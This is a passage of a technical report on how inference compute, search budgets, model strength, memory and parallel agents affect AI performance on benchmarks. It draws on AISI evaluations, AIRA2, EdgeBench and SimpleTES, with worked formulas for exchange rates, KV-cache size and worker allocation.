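Hours are an imperfect measure of effort because two models can do very different amounts of work in the same time. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures effort in tokens instead. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, AISI researchers McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks, most of them with token limits far above the usual ones. On the five benchmarks outside cybersecurity, a model could submit up to 999 answers in each run,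 and the team counted its best one. In half of those runs, the model was also told whether each answer was right, which made the run a small search with an evaluator.

The table shows the average gain on these five benchmarks from raising the budget above its usual range. Since some budgets grew much more than others, the last column gives the gain per tenfold increase, which is the gain divided by the base-10 logarithm of the factor by which the budget grew.

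| Benchmark | Subject | Increase in tokens | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Expert mathematics | 1M to 10M | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | Command-line work | 7.3M to 10M | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 to 5M | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software repair | 16M to 30M | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | Medical questions | 16,000 to 10M | 0.3 | 0.1 |

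TerminalBench may have more room for improvement than its small gain suggests, because its budget grew by only about a third and scores were still rising at the limit for all six models. On HealthBench, using 625 times as many tokens made almost no difference. The FrontierMath figure is rough because it comes from only 12 problems and the gain varied widely between models. On Humanity's Last Exam, allowing multiple submissions added 25 points when the model was told whether its answers were right, but only 9 when it wasn't.

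McFadyen and colleagues also use a quick test for whether a curve has levelled off. They convert the gain from the last doubling of the budget to a rate per tenfold increase, and count anything below one point as weak growth. A curve can be well above that threshold and still be close to its ceiling. Measured in hours instead of tokens, Opus 4.8's rate is about 10.6 points per tenfold increase at the end of the 12-hour runs, yet according to the fit above it has fewer than four points left to gain.

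Cybersecurity tasks had some of the clearest gains. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that success rose by about the same amount with every doubling of the token budget. About 8% of the tasks were solved only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Runs at the larger limit cost about $10 on average.

The token budget also changes a model's time horizon. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates that, at an 80% success rate, the best models' horizon on cybersecurity tasks is roughly 2 hours of human work with 2.5 million tokens per task and 14 hours with 50 million. A low budget cuts off the longest tasks first, because the tokens an agent needs grow with the time a skilled person would take. When the human time doubles, the tokens needed grow by a factor of 1.6 to 2, although individual tasks vary a lot.

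The measured speed of progress also depends on the token limit. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. For models released over the past year, the trend is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, which shortens the doubling time by more than a third. The trend is steeper because newer models gain more from a high limit. Anyone who uses a published horizon in a forecast therefore needs to check that its token limit is close to that of the planned search.

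### AIRA2, a search that trains models

Tokens are a poor measure of effort when most of the computing goes into evaluations, as it does for AIRA2, a research agent from Meta that trains machine-learning models. Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (*AIRA2*, 2026) tested the agent on 30 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate model for a given dataset. Five competitions were easy, 20 medium and five hard.

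The scores in different competitions have different units, so the team converted each result to a percentile rank, the position it would have had on the human leaderboard:

P = 100 × (N − R) / (N − 1)

N is the number of entries and R is the agent's rank, where 1 is the best. Coming 100th out of 1,000 gives a percentile rank of 90.1. The measure reflects progress below the medal positions, but equal gains aren't equally hard, since moving from 80 to 85 means overtaking stronger competitors than moving from 40 to 45.

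AIRA2 keeps a population of candidates and usually has eight workers, each with its own Nvidia H200 chip. Each worker is an agent that can inspect the data, run short experiments and fix errors before it submits a new candidate. When a worker is free, the system gives it a candidate to improve, or sometimes two to combine, without waiting for the other workers to finish. The system is more likely to pick candidates with high scores.

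The team split the labelled examples into 80% for training, 10% for scoring candidates during the search and 10% for choosing the final one. The workers never see the evaluator's data and receive only the scores from the search. The percentile rank comes from the competition's own test data, which plays no part in the search.

Each run lasted 72 hours, and the team did three runs per competition. At eight chips per run, the main version alone needed about 52,000 chip-hours. With Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro as the language model, the average percentile rank was 59.9 after 3 hours, 71.8 after 24 and 76.0 after 72. The rank rose at a rate of about 13 points per tenfold increase in time between 3 and 24 hours, and about 9 points between 24 and 72 hours. The second rate is less certain because it is based on a gain of 4.2 points, only slightly larger than the standard error of about 3.5 points on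 each score. The team also ran the system with one, two and four workers and fitted a formula relating the score to the number of workers and time.

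## Estimating what a stronger model is worth

Hambardzumyan and colleagues ran AIRA2 with both Gemini 3.0 Pro and its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and kept the rest of the system the same. With eight workers, the newer model reached an average percentile rank of 71.7 after 3 hours, while the older one took 24 hours to reach 71.8. At about that rank, switching models saved as much time as making the whole search run eight times faster.

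This ratio is an exchange rate between model strength and search. For a score S, it is

r(S) = t_old(S) / t_new(S)

where t_old and t_new are the times the two models need to reach S. The same ratio works with evaluations or dollars in place of hours. It lets a forecaster treat a new model as a multiple of the search already planned, but only near the score where someone has measured it.

### Why the rate changes with the score

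The table compares the two models at three ranks. The 7.5-hour figure is an interpolation between the published results at 3 and 24 hours, with time on a logarithmic scale.

| Percentile rank | Time with Gemini 3.1 Pro | Time with Gemini 3.0 Pro | Exchange rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 71.7 | 3 hours | about 24 hours | about 8 |
| 76.0 | about 7.5 hours | 72 hours | about 10 |
| 81.5 | 24 hours | more than 72 hours | more than 3 |

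The older model never reached 81.5. At its pace over the last two days of the run, it would have needed about 300 hours to get there, which gives a rate of about 13. If its curve had flattened further, it might never have reached 81.5 at all.

The log-sigmoid curve shows why this happens. Solving it for time gives

t(S) = tmid × (S / (Smax − S))^(1/β)

If two models have the same ceiling Smax and the same steepness β, the exchange rate at every score S is the ratio of their midpoints tmid. If the newer model has a higher ceiling, the rate rises without limit as S approaches the older model's ceiling. The older model can't reach scores above that ceiling with any amount of search.

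The scores in *EdgeBench* show a milder version of the same pattern. GPT-5.5 scored 36.8 after 2 hours, and GPT-5.4 took about 6.4 hours to match it, a rate of 3.2. The rate rose to about 4.3 at 39.3, GPT-5.4's final score after 12 hours. Service interruptions late in GPT-5.4's runs may account for some of that rise.

The rate also depends on the measure used. After 3 hours, 28.9% of AIRA2's runs with Gemini 3.1 had reached a gold-medal score. Runs with Gemini 3.0 would have taken about 14 hours to reach that share, so the rate by this measure is less than 5.

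The standard errors of about 3.5 points also make the rate quite uncertain. If the errors were independent, a difference of one standard error would move the rate from 8 down to about 3 or up to more than 24. The real range is probably narrower, because both models entered the same 30 competitions and much of the spread comes from differences between competitions.

The rate may not carry over to new problems either. Many winning Kaggle solutions are public, and Hambardzumyan and colleagues warn that the models may have been trained on them. If Gemini 3.1 has memorized more of them than Gemini 3.0 has, some of the eightfold saving would disappear on a problem nobody has solved.

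Calculating the exchange rate from measured scores is safer than using a fitted formula. The AIRA2 team adjusted its formula to Gemini 3.1 using runs with one and two workers, then predicted the eight-worker runs with a typical error of 3.6 points. That is good overall, but at 3 hours the formula gives a rank of only about 62, well below the measured 71.7. Using the formula would therefore put the exchange rate at 3 hours below 1.5.

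### Counting the cost of the model

A stronger model may save hours without saving money, because it may cost more to run. *LabBook* (2026) compares search systems by what they spend on model calls, because counts of steps or tokens don't reliably reflect cost. One step can involve several model calls in one system and a single call in another, and input, cached and output tokens have different prices.

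A forecaster should add the cost of evaluations. Let m be the cost of one proposal from a model and e the cost of evaluating it. The stronger model is cheaper for reaching a given score if

n_old / n_new > (m_new + e) / (m_old + e)

where n_old and n_new are the numbers of candidates that the two models need. Suppose a proposal costs 1 cent from the weaker model and 20 cents from the stronger one. If an evaluation costs a tenth of a cent, the stronger model has to manage with about one-eighteenth as many candidates. If an evaluation costs a dollar, it only has to save about 16% of them. Expensive evaluations therefore favour strong models, while cheap ones make it practical to use a weak model and search more.

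In one experiment, larger models did better than smaller ones for the same number of calls, but most of the advantage disappeared when they were compared for the same number of arithmetic operations. Xing, He and colleagues (2026), in *Compute Allocation for Self-Evolving LLMs*, tested versions of the open model Qwen3 on three geometry problems, with the same search method, evaluator and starting program for each. On a problem about spacing 16 points evenly, the versions with 4, 8 and 14 billion weights got almost the same results for the same number of operations. On circle packing, so did the 8- and 14-billion versions, until they neared the record.

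Extra search could substitute for a stronger model only when the model was already fairly capable at the task, because weaker models can rarely make use of it. In Xing and colleagues' fitted formula for circle packing, doubling the number of steps in a single chain of attempts cuts the remaining gap to the record by about 34% with the 8-billion-parameter version, but by only about 5% with the 1.7-billion-parameter version.

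The experiment compared model sizes within one family, so it doesn't show what a new generation is worth. Better training can make a newer model stronger without more computation per token. Search may also add less to newer models. When McFadyen and colleagues divided a fixed token budget among ten independent attempts, newer models generally benefited less than older ones. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 all did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one. An exchange rate from an older pair of models may therefore be wrong for a newer pair.

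### EdgeBench's trend across models

Knowing how quickly models are getting better at search helps in forecasting beyond the next model. To separate what a model learned during a run from what it already knew, ByteDance chose 18 EdgeBench tasks where the models made similar first attempts, scoring 6.9 out of 100 on average. It then measured how many points each model gained in two hours, averaged over the tasks, with three runs per task.

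The gain rose about eightfold in the 221 days between the releases of GPT-5-Codex in September 2025 and GPT-5.5 in April 2026. An eightfold rise is three doublings, so the doubling time based on these two models alone is about 74 days. ByteDance estimates a doubling time of roughly three months by fitting a straight line to the logarithms of the gains of the two leading models at each release date.

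The estimates differ because the line also takes account of the models released in between. With a doubling time of 91 days, the gain would have grown about 5.4 times in 221 days. The growth between the two end models was about 1.5 times as large as that, because GPT-5-Codex was below the line, GPT-5.5 was above it, or both. Rounding the doubling time to "roughly three months" may explain part of the difference.

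A small error in the first gain can change the endpoint calculation substantially because the first gain is the smaller number. Suppose the gains were 4 and 32 points. If the first gain were really 5, the growth would be 6.4-fold and the doubling time 83 days. If it were 3, the doubling time would be 65 days. With only 18 tasks and about seven months of releases, an error this size could easily go unnoticed.

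Small differences in the doubling time make a large difference over a year. A doubling time of 74 days implies about 31-fold annual growth, and one of 91 days implies about 16-fold. Neither rate could continue for long on these tasks, because a model that starts at 7 points can gain at most 93. If GPT-5.5 gained more than about 6 points in two hours, even the slower rate would exceed that limit within a year.

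If a newer model gains eight times as many points as an older one in the same time, how long the older model needs to match that gain depends on its curve. Near the bottom of a log-sigmoid curve, the score grows roughly as t^β, so the older model needs about eight times as long if β is 1 and about 64 times as long if β is 0.5. Further up the curve, it may never gain that many points. EdgeBench's trend is good evidence that newer models progress faster in a short run, but a forecaster still needs both models' curves to convert that progress into time saved.

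### What makes a model good at search

ByteDance found that later models improved their best score with a larger share of their submissions, while the number of submissions changed unevenly from model to model.

A larger experiment on older models also found that frequent improvement matters. In *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran the same evolutionary search with 15 models on eight tasks, including finding short routes between cities, writing rules for packing items into bins, discovering equations from data and improving another model's prompts. Each run had 30 rounds of 10 proposals, and every model ran each task twice from the same starting candidates. The 72,000 model calls cost about $500.

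The team measured a model's first-try skill as the best of 12 answers it gave without any search. This score predicted the final result fairly well on most tasks, though not on equation discovery. But models with almost the same first-try skill often reached very different final results. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral 7B started at a similar level on the 60-city route problem, but Gemini kept improving its routes, while Mistral kept proposing very different routes with little benefit.

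The share of rounds that produced a new best candidate explained about twice as much of the variation in final results as first-try skill did. Novelty, measured as a candidate's distance from the closest earlier one, had no significant effect on the final result. It made an improvement more likely in rounds where the candidates stayed close together, but not in rounds where they were scattered.

This evidence is partly circular, because a run with more improvements will usually end with a higher score. Zhang and colleagues therefore also had a second model write some of the proposals. This model had similar first-try skill but was worse at improving existing candidates. As its share of the proposals grew, results got much worse on the route and bin-packing problems. The effect was weaker and less consistent on prompts for summarising dialogue. The two models may also have differed in other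 ways, so the experiment doesn't completely isolate the effect of skill at improving candidates.

Most of the models in the study, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and the Llama 3 family, were well out of date by the time it appeared in 2026. EdgeBench supports the general finding with newer models, but it also shows that improving often isn't enough to finish ahead. Over 12 hours, GPT-5.4 had the highest share of submissions that improved its best score, yet it finished well behind Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Average progress per attempt is the chance of an improvement multiplied by its average size, so a model that improves often can still fall behind if its improvements are small.

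To compare two models for a planned search, a forecaster can give both the same partly improved candidates and record how often each model improves them and by how much. Some of the candidates should already be strong, since improvements become rarer as a search goes on. Testing only first answers could lead the forecaster to pick the wrong model. In Zhang and colleagues' study, DeepSeek-V3 did best in the first round but didn't make the largest gains over the full search.

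### When a weaker model with more search wins

Ye and colleagues report the opposite result from AIRA2. Their search system, SimpleTES, used OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models on 21 scientific problems and consistently beat results from stronger models. For example, it more than doubled the speed of a widely used program for LASSO, a statistical method that selects the most useful variables.

To turn this into an exchange rate, a forecaster needs to know how much searching each side did. SimpleTES runs C parallel chains of L successive steps, trying K candidates at each step and keeping the best. The system's code repository, WILL's *SimpleTES*, puts total evaluations at roughly C × L × K. A condensed news article, Machine Heart's *Open‑Source Models Dominate 21 Scientific Discovery Tasks with SimpleTES*, gives C = 32, L = 100 and K = 16, which would make 51,200 evaluations per problem.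 Akhbari gives a budget of only 100 evaluation runs per task, but that figure may be L, the number of steps in one chain.

Searches with stronger models are often much smaller. *Dream-RSI* (2026), which used Gemini 3.1 Pro on some similar problems, allowed at most 550 calls to its agent for LASSO and 1,100 for circle packing. If the figure of 51,200 is right, SimpleTES made 47 to 93 times as many evaluations as Dream-RSI allowed agent calls. This comparison is only rough, because Dream-RSI wasn't among the systems SimpleTES had to beat, and one agent call can involve much more work than one gpt-oss proposal.

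In at least one comparison, both the model and the search system differed. The task was to find a formula for how a model's performance changes with scale. On Wizwand's leaderboard page *Data Science on Scaling Law Discovery u_shape*, SimpleTES with gpt-oss-120b has an R² of −0.008, and a different agent running on GPT-5 has −0.305. An R² of 1 means perfect predictions and 0 means predictions no better than always guessing the average, so SimpleTES scored higher, but its formula was about as accurate as guessing the average.

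A narrow win can also depend on how scores are reported. In a programming contest run by the Japanese site AtCoder, SimpleTES scored about 0.1% more than TTT-Discover, which also used a gpt-oss model. But *Evolving in Thought Space* notes that the SimpleTES score was the best of ten submissions.

The evidence doesn't show that the budgets were comparable, and if the reported settings are right, SimpleTES probably had the larger budget on many of the problems. Its results still show that a weaker model can beat published results from stronger ones when evaluations are cheap enough to run by the thousand. If each evaluation cost a dollar, the same search would cost more than $50,000 per problem before model fees.

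A fair test would run both models in the same search system and count the evaluations each needs to reach the same score. SimpleTES lets users change the model with a single setting, so anyone with a suitable evaluator could run this test.

### Training on successful searches

Search can also make the model itself stronger. Ye and colleagues trained models on successful searches, and those models did better on new problems and searched more efficiently on the original ones.

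According to Machine Heart, the training judges each chain as a whole and keeps only those with the best final results. A step that lowers the score can still count as useful if it leads to a better candidate later. This suits search, where the first version of a good idea often performs worse than a polished version of an older one.

Whether the training is worthwhile depends on how many related problems follow. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that it is wasteful to reason at length about the same kind of failure each time instead of learning the solution once. If the training used as much compute as 20 searches and halved the compute needed for each later search, it would take 40 more problems to save as much compute as the training used. A forecaster would also have to measure the exchange rate again after the training, using problems that weren't in the training records.

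Keeping notes on what a search has found can sometimes work better than training the model on it. *Can Test-Time Memory Evolution Outperform Test-Time Training for Scientific Discovery?* (2026) compared training a model during a search with leaving it unchanged and improving a separate store of notes. The notes gave better results on all five tasks. On the Erdős minimum overlap problem, a question about how evenly the differences between two sets of numbers can be spread, they also cut the running time from 11.7 hours to 4.9, excluding evaluations, and used 84% less computation. The tests covered only learning within a single problem, so training may still be better at carrying what a model has learned to the next one.

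## Estimating what memory adds

The notes that outperformed training in that comparison are one form of memory. A search can also keep what it has found in the model's context window, or in files and databases that last for a single run. A forecaster should estimate what each form adds separately, because they affect the next proposal differently and have different costs.

### Where a search keeps what it has found

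The *context window* is the text that a model can read while it writes. It contains the instructions, the model's earlier reasoning, its code and the output of tests. Everything in the window can directly affect the model's next proposal. If a test failed an hour ago and the error message is still in the window, the model can avoid repeating the mistake without looking anything up. When the window fills, the software around the model usually replaces the older text with a summary. This step, called compaction, can drop details that matter later.

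Files and candidate databases can hold far more than a context window, but they affect a proposal only when the agent or the search system copies part of them into the prompt, so the choice of what to copy matters. Dehghan Tarzjani and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs*, used search to write programs that divide a 5G cell's capacity among several services, some with a guaranteed speed. Each revision prompt contained the code of one of the four best programs, its score and a summary of its behaviour. The summary included how often each service got its guaranteed speed, since the score alone would not have shown which service had missed its target.

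Lessons carried between runs change where the next run starts. Akhbari's examples are reusable routines and condensed summaries of past runs. Akhbari also includes the candidate database of an evolutionary search, because it passes candidates from one generation to the next. This report treats the whole search as one run, so it groups the database with the run's files.

The 5G experiment gives a rough estimate of how much the last two stores add. Dehghan Tarzjani and Krishnamachari compared three methods with the same number of proposals and tested the resulting programs on conditions not used in the search. When the model wrote every proposal from the same prompt, the best program closed 16.3% of the gap between a simple baseline and a reference controller that had access to the true state of the radio channels. Keeping and revising the best programs closed 32.1%. Doing this and also starting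 from an existing program closed 51.0%, although the starting program itself may account for some of that. Revision prompts are also longer, so the same number of proposals doesn't mean the same amount of compute.

### One long run or six fresh starts

A score can rise over a long run even if memory isn't helping, because more attempts give more chances of a lucky result. To measure the effect of memory, ByteDance ran Claude Opus 4.8 on 17 tasks from *EdgeBench* in two ways, each with twelve hours per task. In one, the agent worked continuously and kept its files and feedback. In the other, it made six independent two-hour attempts, and ByteDance deleted everything between them except the best result. The continuous version scored 43.0 on average and the other 36.1.

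The 6.9-point difference is the value of memory that goes back more than two hours. It understates the value of memory as a whole, because the agent could still use everything it had learned within each two-hour attempt. A search with no memory between proposals would probably have done worse.

The gravitational-wave task described earlier shows how a restart can lose progress. The agent spent its first 11 submissions getting a basic analysis to work reliably. At its average pace of one submission every 3.2 minutes, that took about 35 minutes, more than a quarter of a two-hour attempt. In the final hours, it kept its model of the source fixed and corrected the remaining errors. One component of the score rose from about 47 to 95, adding roughly seven points to the total. A fresh attempt would have had to rebuild the model before making those corrections.

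The test covers one model and one way of dividing the time. Three four-hour attempts might have come closer to the continuous run, since less time would have gone to setup. Six fresh starts can run in parallel and finish in two hours, which may matter more to some users than the lost points.

### What a longer context window is worth

ByteDance also compared two context windows on 42 tasks, again with Opus 4.8. The version with a million tokens scored 5.8 points higher than the one with 200,000 after 2 hours and 4.4 points higher after 12, although both could keep files and notes outside the window. The agent's files evidently didn't make up for everything it lost when the smaller window filled.

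This gain can be converted into time saved, as with a stronger model. The curve fitted earlier to Opus 4.8's scores describes runs that mostly used the million-token window. It reaches 39.0 at 2 hours and is 5.8 points lower at about 1.2 hours. It reaches 51.3 at 12 hours and is 4.4 points lower at about 4.9 hours. If the 42 tasks follow a similar curve, the longer window made the search about 1.6 times as fast at 2 hours and about 2.5 times as fast at 12. The time saved grows even though the gain in points shrinks, because the curve flattens.

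Context length also complicates the comparison between models in *EdgeBench*. The GPT models had windows of 256,000 tokens, and the two Chinese models had 200,000. Opus 4.8, which had a longer window, finished 2.9 points ahead of GPT-5.5. That is less than the 4.4 points that the longer window added on the smaller set of tasks, so GPT-5.5 might have finished first if their windows had been equal. A forecaster who estimates model strength from these scores and then adds the effect of a longer window would therefore count some of the benefit of memory twice.

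### When fresh starts do as well

In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) found much less benefit from elaborate forms of memory. Their simplest method, random sampling, is best-of-N with the same prompt every time, so it has no memory. Their other method, sequential conditioned sampling, shows the model a random selection of earlier programs that ran without errors. It has memory but does not favour the better programs.

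The team compared both methods with ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve, and with AIDE, a system built for Kaggle competitions. The last two columns show the number of tasks on which each simple method did at least as well as the established system.

| Tasks | Limit per task | Established system | Random sampling | Sequential sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical bounds | $20 | ShinkaEvolve | 4 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
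| Optimisation programs | 50 programs | ShinkaEvolve | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Machine-learning competitions | 24 hours | AIDE | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

Fresh starts seem to do well when one proposal can contain most of a good solution. In the mathematical problems, each proposal is a program that can run its own numerical search for good values, so even the first may get close to the best result that the problem's formulation allows. On the uncertainty inequality problem, every method lowered the known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521 and stopped there. When the team reformulated the problem to cover a larger class of functions, every method reached 0.3482, a far larger gain than any difference in memory produced.

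Memory can also make a search worse. Gideoni and colleagues suggest that ShinkaEvolve did badly on the optimisation tasks partly because its programs, unlike independent attempts, build on earlier ones, so an early mistake can lead the search down a poor path. With only 50 programs, it has little chance to recover.

Machine-learning competitions are different because a useful program has several parts that must work together, and most first versions need debugging. AIDE outperformed random sampling in eight of the ten competitions. Gideoni and colleagues also found that written feedback mattered on these tasks, though it wasn't important everywhere. The 5G controllers seem similar, since revising a program with a report on its faults worked about twice as well as writing new programs.

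The mathematical results are less certain than they appear in the table. The team could afford only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem. ShinkaEvolve also used cheaper models for some of its proposals, while the simple methods always used Gemini 2.5 Pro. One problem was to find as many spheres as possible that can touch a central sphere in 11 dimensions. The simple methods reached 438 and ShinkaEvolve reached 402. AlphaEvolve had reached 593, probably with a much larger budget and more expert guidance.

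Gideoni and colleagues expect their finding to hold for larger budgets. They cite later work on formal proofs, where a very simple system was competitive with AlphaEvolve at hundreds of dollars per experiment. But a simple system may still use memory. Their sequential method did better than the other simple method on both the mathematical problems and the competitions, so the results are stronger evidence against complicated rules for choosing candidates than against keeping candidates at all.

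Their tests also show how easily the effect of human advice in a prompt can be mistaken for the effect of memory. ShinkaEvolve's usual prompt for circle packing gives the best known score and advises using larger circles in the middle and smaller ones at the edges. It matched its published result in all three runs with that prompt, but in only one of three with a prompt that left out most of the advice. People supplied the advice, but it works like a lesson from an earlier run. Six runs are too few to measure the effect precisely, but a fair test of memory should give every method the same prompt.

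### Going beyond the compute used in training

A long history helps only if the model can use it. A model trains on tasks up to a certain length, and it may not benefit from working longer than that. In *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, an essay for the research organisation Forethought, Tillman (2026) uses the term *compute extrapolation* for cases where a model's results keep improving as it uses more computing per task than it did in training.

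Suppose a model's reasoning never exceeded 100,000 tokens in training. Without compute extrapolation, the model might improve as its token limit rises to 100,000 but gain nothing from a limit of a million, whereas with extrapolation it would continue to improve.

Tillman sets the reference point N so that tasks using no more than N account for 99% of all training compute. Tillman doesn't use the single longest training task because one unusual task would teach the model very little. Two measures then describe what happens beyond N.

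The *ceiling* is the multiple of N at which performance stops rising. A model that improves until it uses 20 times N has a ceiling of 20. The *slope* compares the actual gain beyond N with the gain that the earlier trend would predict. If f is a curve fitted to the scores below N, and S(C) is the measured score with an amount of computing C, the slope is

p = (S(C) − f(N)) / (f(C) − f(N))

A slope of 1 means the earlier trend continues unchanged, and 0 means no improvement. For example, suppose N is 100,000 tokens, the model scores 40 at N, and the earlier trend adds 10 points for each tenfold increase in tokens. The trend then predicts 50 at a million tokens. If the model scores 46, the slope is 6/10, or 0.6. If it scores 48 at ten million tokens, where the trend predicts 60, the slope is down to 8/20, or 0.4. If more tokens add nothing after that, the ceiling is 100, because ten million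 is 100 times N.

Tillman thinks early reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, probably stopped improving at about the limit of their training. He thinks AI companies began to master compute extrapolation only in the past year, and perhaps only in some fields. Outsiders can't easily check this because companies don't publish how much computing their models used per task in training. A public curve can show that a score is still rising, but not whether the model has passed N.

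The public evidence is mixed. *EdgeBench*'s S-shaped curve still fitted the average scores of two models on 18 tasks when ByteDance extended the runs to 72 hours, so there was no sign of a sudden stop. AISI points out that a score still rising at the end of a test is only a lower bound on what the model can do. But MIRI, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced AI, reports in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* that performance levelled off beyond a certain number of tokens in every period of model releases it examined. A model can improve well beyond N and still reach a ceiling, so this result doesn't rule out compute extrapolation, but it does make it unwise to assume by default that there is no ceiling.

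Tillman expects high ceilings mainly where small steps forward are easy to recognise, as in mathematics and cybersecurity. An automatic evaluator that gives partial credit makes these steps easy to recognise, so searchable tasks should be among the most favourable cases. He also expects better management of the context window to raise the ceiling and the slope.

A search can also avoid the problem by dividing the work into short pieces. AlphaEvolve makes a new call to its model for each proposal, so each call can stay within the lengths the model was trained on, even if the search lasts for weeks. A low ceiling then limits how much thought can go into one proposal, but not how long the search can run. An agent that works continuously for days depends much more on compute extrapolation.

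### The hardware cost of a long context

A long context window takes up a lot of hardware memory. When a model reads a token, each of its layers computes two sets of numbers, called keys and values, which the model uses again for every later token. The chips store them in a cache to avoid computing them again. For a standard design, the size of the cache in bytes is

2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × bytes per number × tokens

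The formula multiplies by 2 because the model stores both keys and values. Key-value heads are the parallel parts of a layer that each store their own keys and values, and the head size is how many numbers make up one token's key or value in each head. A model with 80 layers, 8 key-value heads, a head size of 128 and 2 bytes per number needs 327,680 bytes per token, or about 66 GB for 200,000 tokens and 328 GB for a million.

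A larger cache for each attempt leaves room for fewer parallel attempts on the same chips. A server with eight Nvidia H200 chips has 1,128 GB of hardware memory. A model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 140 GB, leaving 988 GB. That is enough for three attempts with full million-token windows, or 15 with 200,000 tokens each. A real server would fit slightly fewer because it also needs working space. A long context can also slow an attempt down, because the chips must read the stored keys and values to produce each new token.

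Model designers can shrink the cache by reducing any factor in the formula. The example model already saves memory by using only 8 key-value heads. With 64, a million tokens would take about 2,600 GB. Using one byte per number instead of two halves the cache. DeepSeek's models since V2 store one compressed set of numbers per token in each layer, instead of separate keys and values for every head. DeepSeek-V3 stores 576 numbers per token in each layer, compared with 2,048 in the example. In other models, such as Google's Gemma 3, most layers use only recent tokens.

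The table applies these changes to the same 80-layer model and the same server. The figures are illustrative and ignore working space.

| Design | Cache for a million tokens | Attempts that fit in 988 GB |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 328 GB | 3 |
| One byte per number | 164 GB | 6 |
| 576 compressed numbers per layer | 92 GB | 10 |
| Full history in 20 layers, last 4,096 tokens in the other 60 | 83 GB | 11 |
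| Same 20-layer design with one byte per number | 41 GB | 23 |

With the smallest of these caches, the server can hold more million-token attempts than the original design could at 200,000 tokens. But a smaller cache may lose information, so two models with million-token windows may not make equally good use of an old test result. ByteDance's gain of 4.4 to 5.8 points applies to Opus 4.8, and a forecaster planning to use another model would need to repeat the comparison with it.

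## Choosing between parallel attempts and longer runs

A server with room for 23 long attempts can run them all at once, or run a few and let each continue for longer. The results can differ a lot even if the total number of attempts is the same. In a sequence, each attempt can start from the best candidate so far and avoid earlier mistakes. Attempts that run at the same time can use one another's results only if the search system shares them.

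### What sharing results can save

Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, use a simple model to show how much sharing can save. A task needs m improvements in a fixed order, and an evaluator confirms each one. If Xᵢⱼ is the time agent i needs to find improvement j, the time to finish the task with k agents is

independent agents: T = minᵢ (Xᵢ₁ + Xᵢ₂ + … + Xᵢₘ)

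sharing agents: T = minᵢ Xᵢ₁ + minᵢ Xᵢ₂ + … + minᵢ Xᵢₘ

Independent agents finish early only if one of them is quick at every stage. If the agents share their results, a different agent can be the quick one at each stage, and the others continue from its result.

Suppose an agent has to find ten improvements, each takes an hour on average, and the chance of finding one is the same at every moment. One agent then needs 10 hours on average. The fastest of four agents working independently needs about 7 hours, while four agents that share their improvements need 2.5. The four that share use 10 agent-hours in total, the same as the single agent, and the four independent agents use about 28.

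Real teams save less time. If the four agents often try the same ideas and together search only as well as two, they need 5 hours. Slow evaluations also reduce the saving. Even without that overlap, if confirming each improvement took another hour, one agent would need 20 hours and the team 12.5, making the team only 1.6 times as fast.

*Parallel AI Agent Collaboration as Graph-Structured Distributed Block Optimization* (2026) reports a similar effect in software repair. On programs with 32 modules, the estimated speed-up from working in parallel was 3.69 times if checks took no time, but only 2.42 times if each check took a minute. On programs with four modules, parallel agents were slower than a single agent.

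### AIRA2 with one, four and eight GPUs

Hambardzumyan and colleagues tested sharing directly with AIRA2, the agent that trains models for Kaggle competitions. They ran it with different numbers of GPUs, and also with eight GPUs that did not share a population. The table shows average percentile ranks with Gemini 3.0 Pro.

| Set-up | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| One GPU, building on earlier candidates | 41.3 | 56.8 | 63.5 |
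| Eight GPUs, nothing shared | 54.7 | 64.0 | 65.2 |
| Four GPUs, shared population | 56.9 | 71.2 | 76.5 |
| Eight GPUs, shared population | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |

Without a shared population, eight GPUs were much faster than one at first but gained only 1.2 points in the last two days. They finished about level with the single GPU, which was still improving. Eight GPUs with a shared population kept improving and finished almost 11 points higher.

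Sharing may not account for all of that difference. In the version without sharing, each agent also restarted from scratch after every submission. Running eight separate populations would show how much of the gain comes from sharing between GPUs and how much from keeping earlier candidates.

Eight GPUs also did better than one with the same total computing. The shared version was 3.1 points ahead after 24 GPU-hours (three hours on eight GPUs or a day on one) and 7.5 points ahead after 144. It was slightly behind at the start, probably because it spent its first few GPU-hours creating a varied set of candidates.

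### A formula for workers and time

The AIRA2 team fitted a formula to the runs with one, two, four and eight workers, each with its own GPU:

P = 100g / (g + 1), where g = a log(ct + 1) log(bN + 1)

P is the percentile rank, N the number of workers and t the time in hours. The fitted values are a = 0.973, c = 2.631 and b = 4.854. The formula reproduces the published scores when the logarithms are base 10. For one GPU and 24 hours, the two logarithms are 1.807 and 0.767, so g is 1.35 and P is about 57, close to the measured 56.8. Natural logarithms would give 88.

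The predicted score is about 70 for four GPUs running for 24 hours and about 63 for one GPU running for 72 hours. The measured scores were 71.2 and 63.5. Using four GPUs takes a third more computing, but the predicted score is about seven points higher and the result comes two days sooner.

The formula also gives the best split of a fixed budget of C GPU-hours. It treats ct and bN in the same way, so when N × t is fixed, g is largest where the two are equal. The best number of workers is therefore

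N = √(cC / b)

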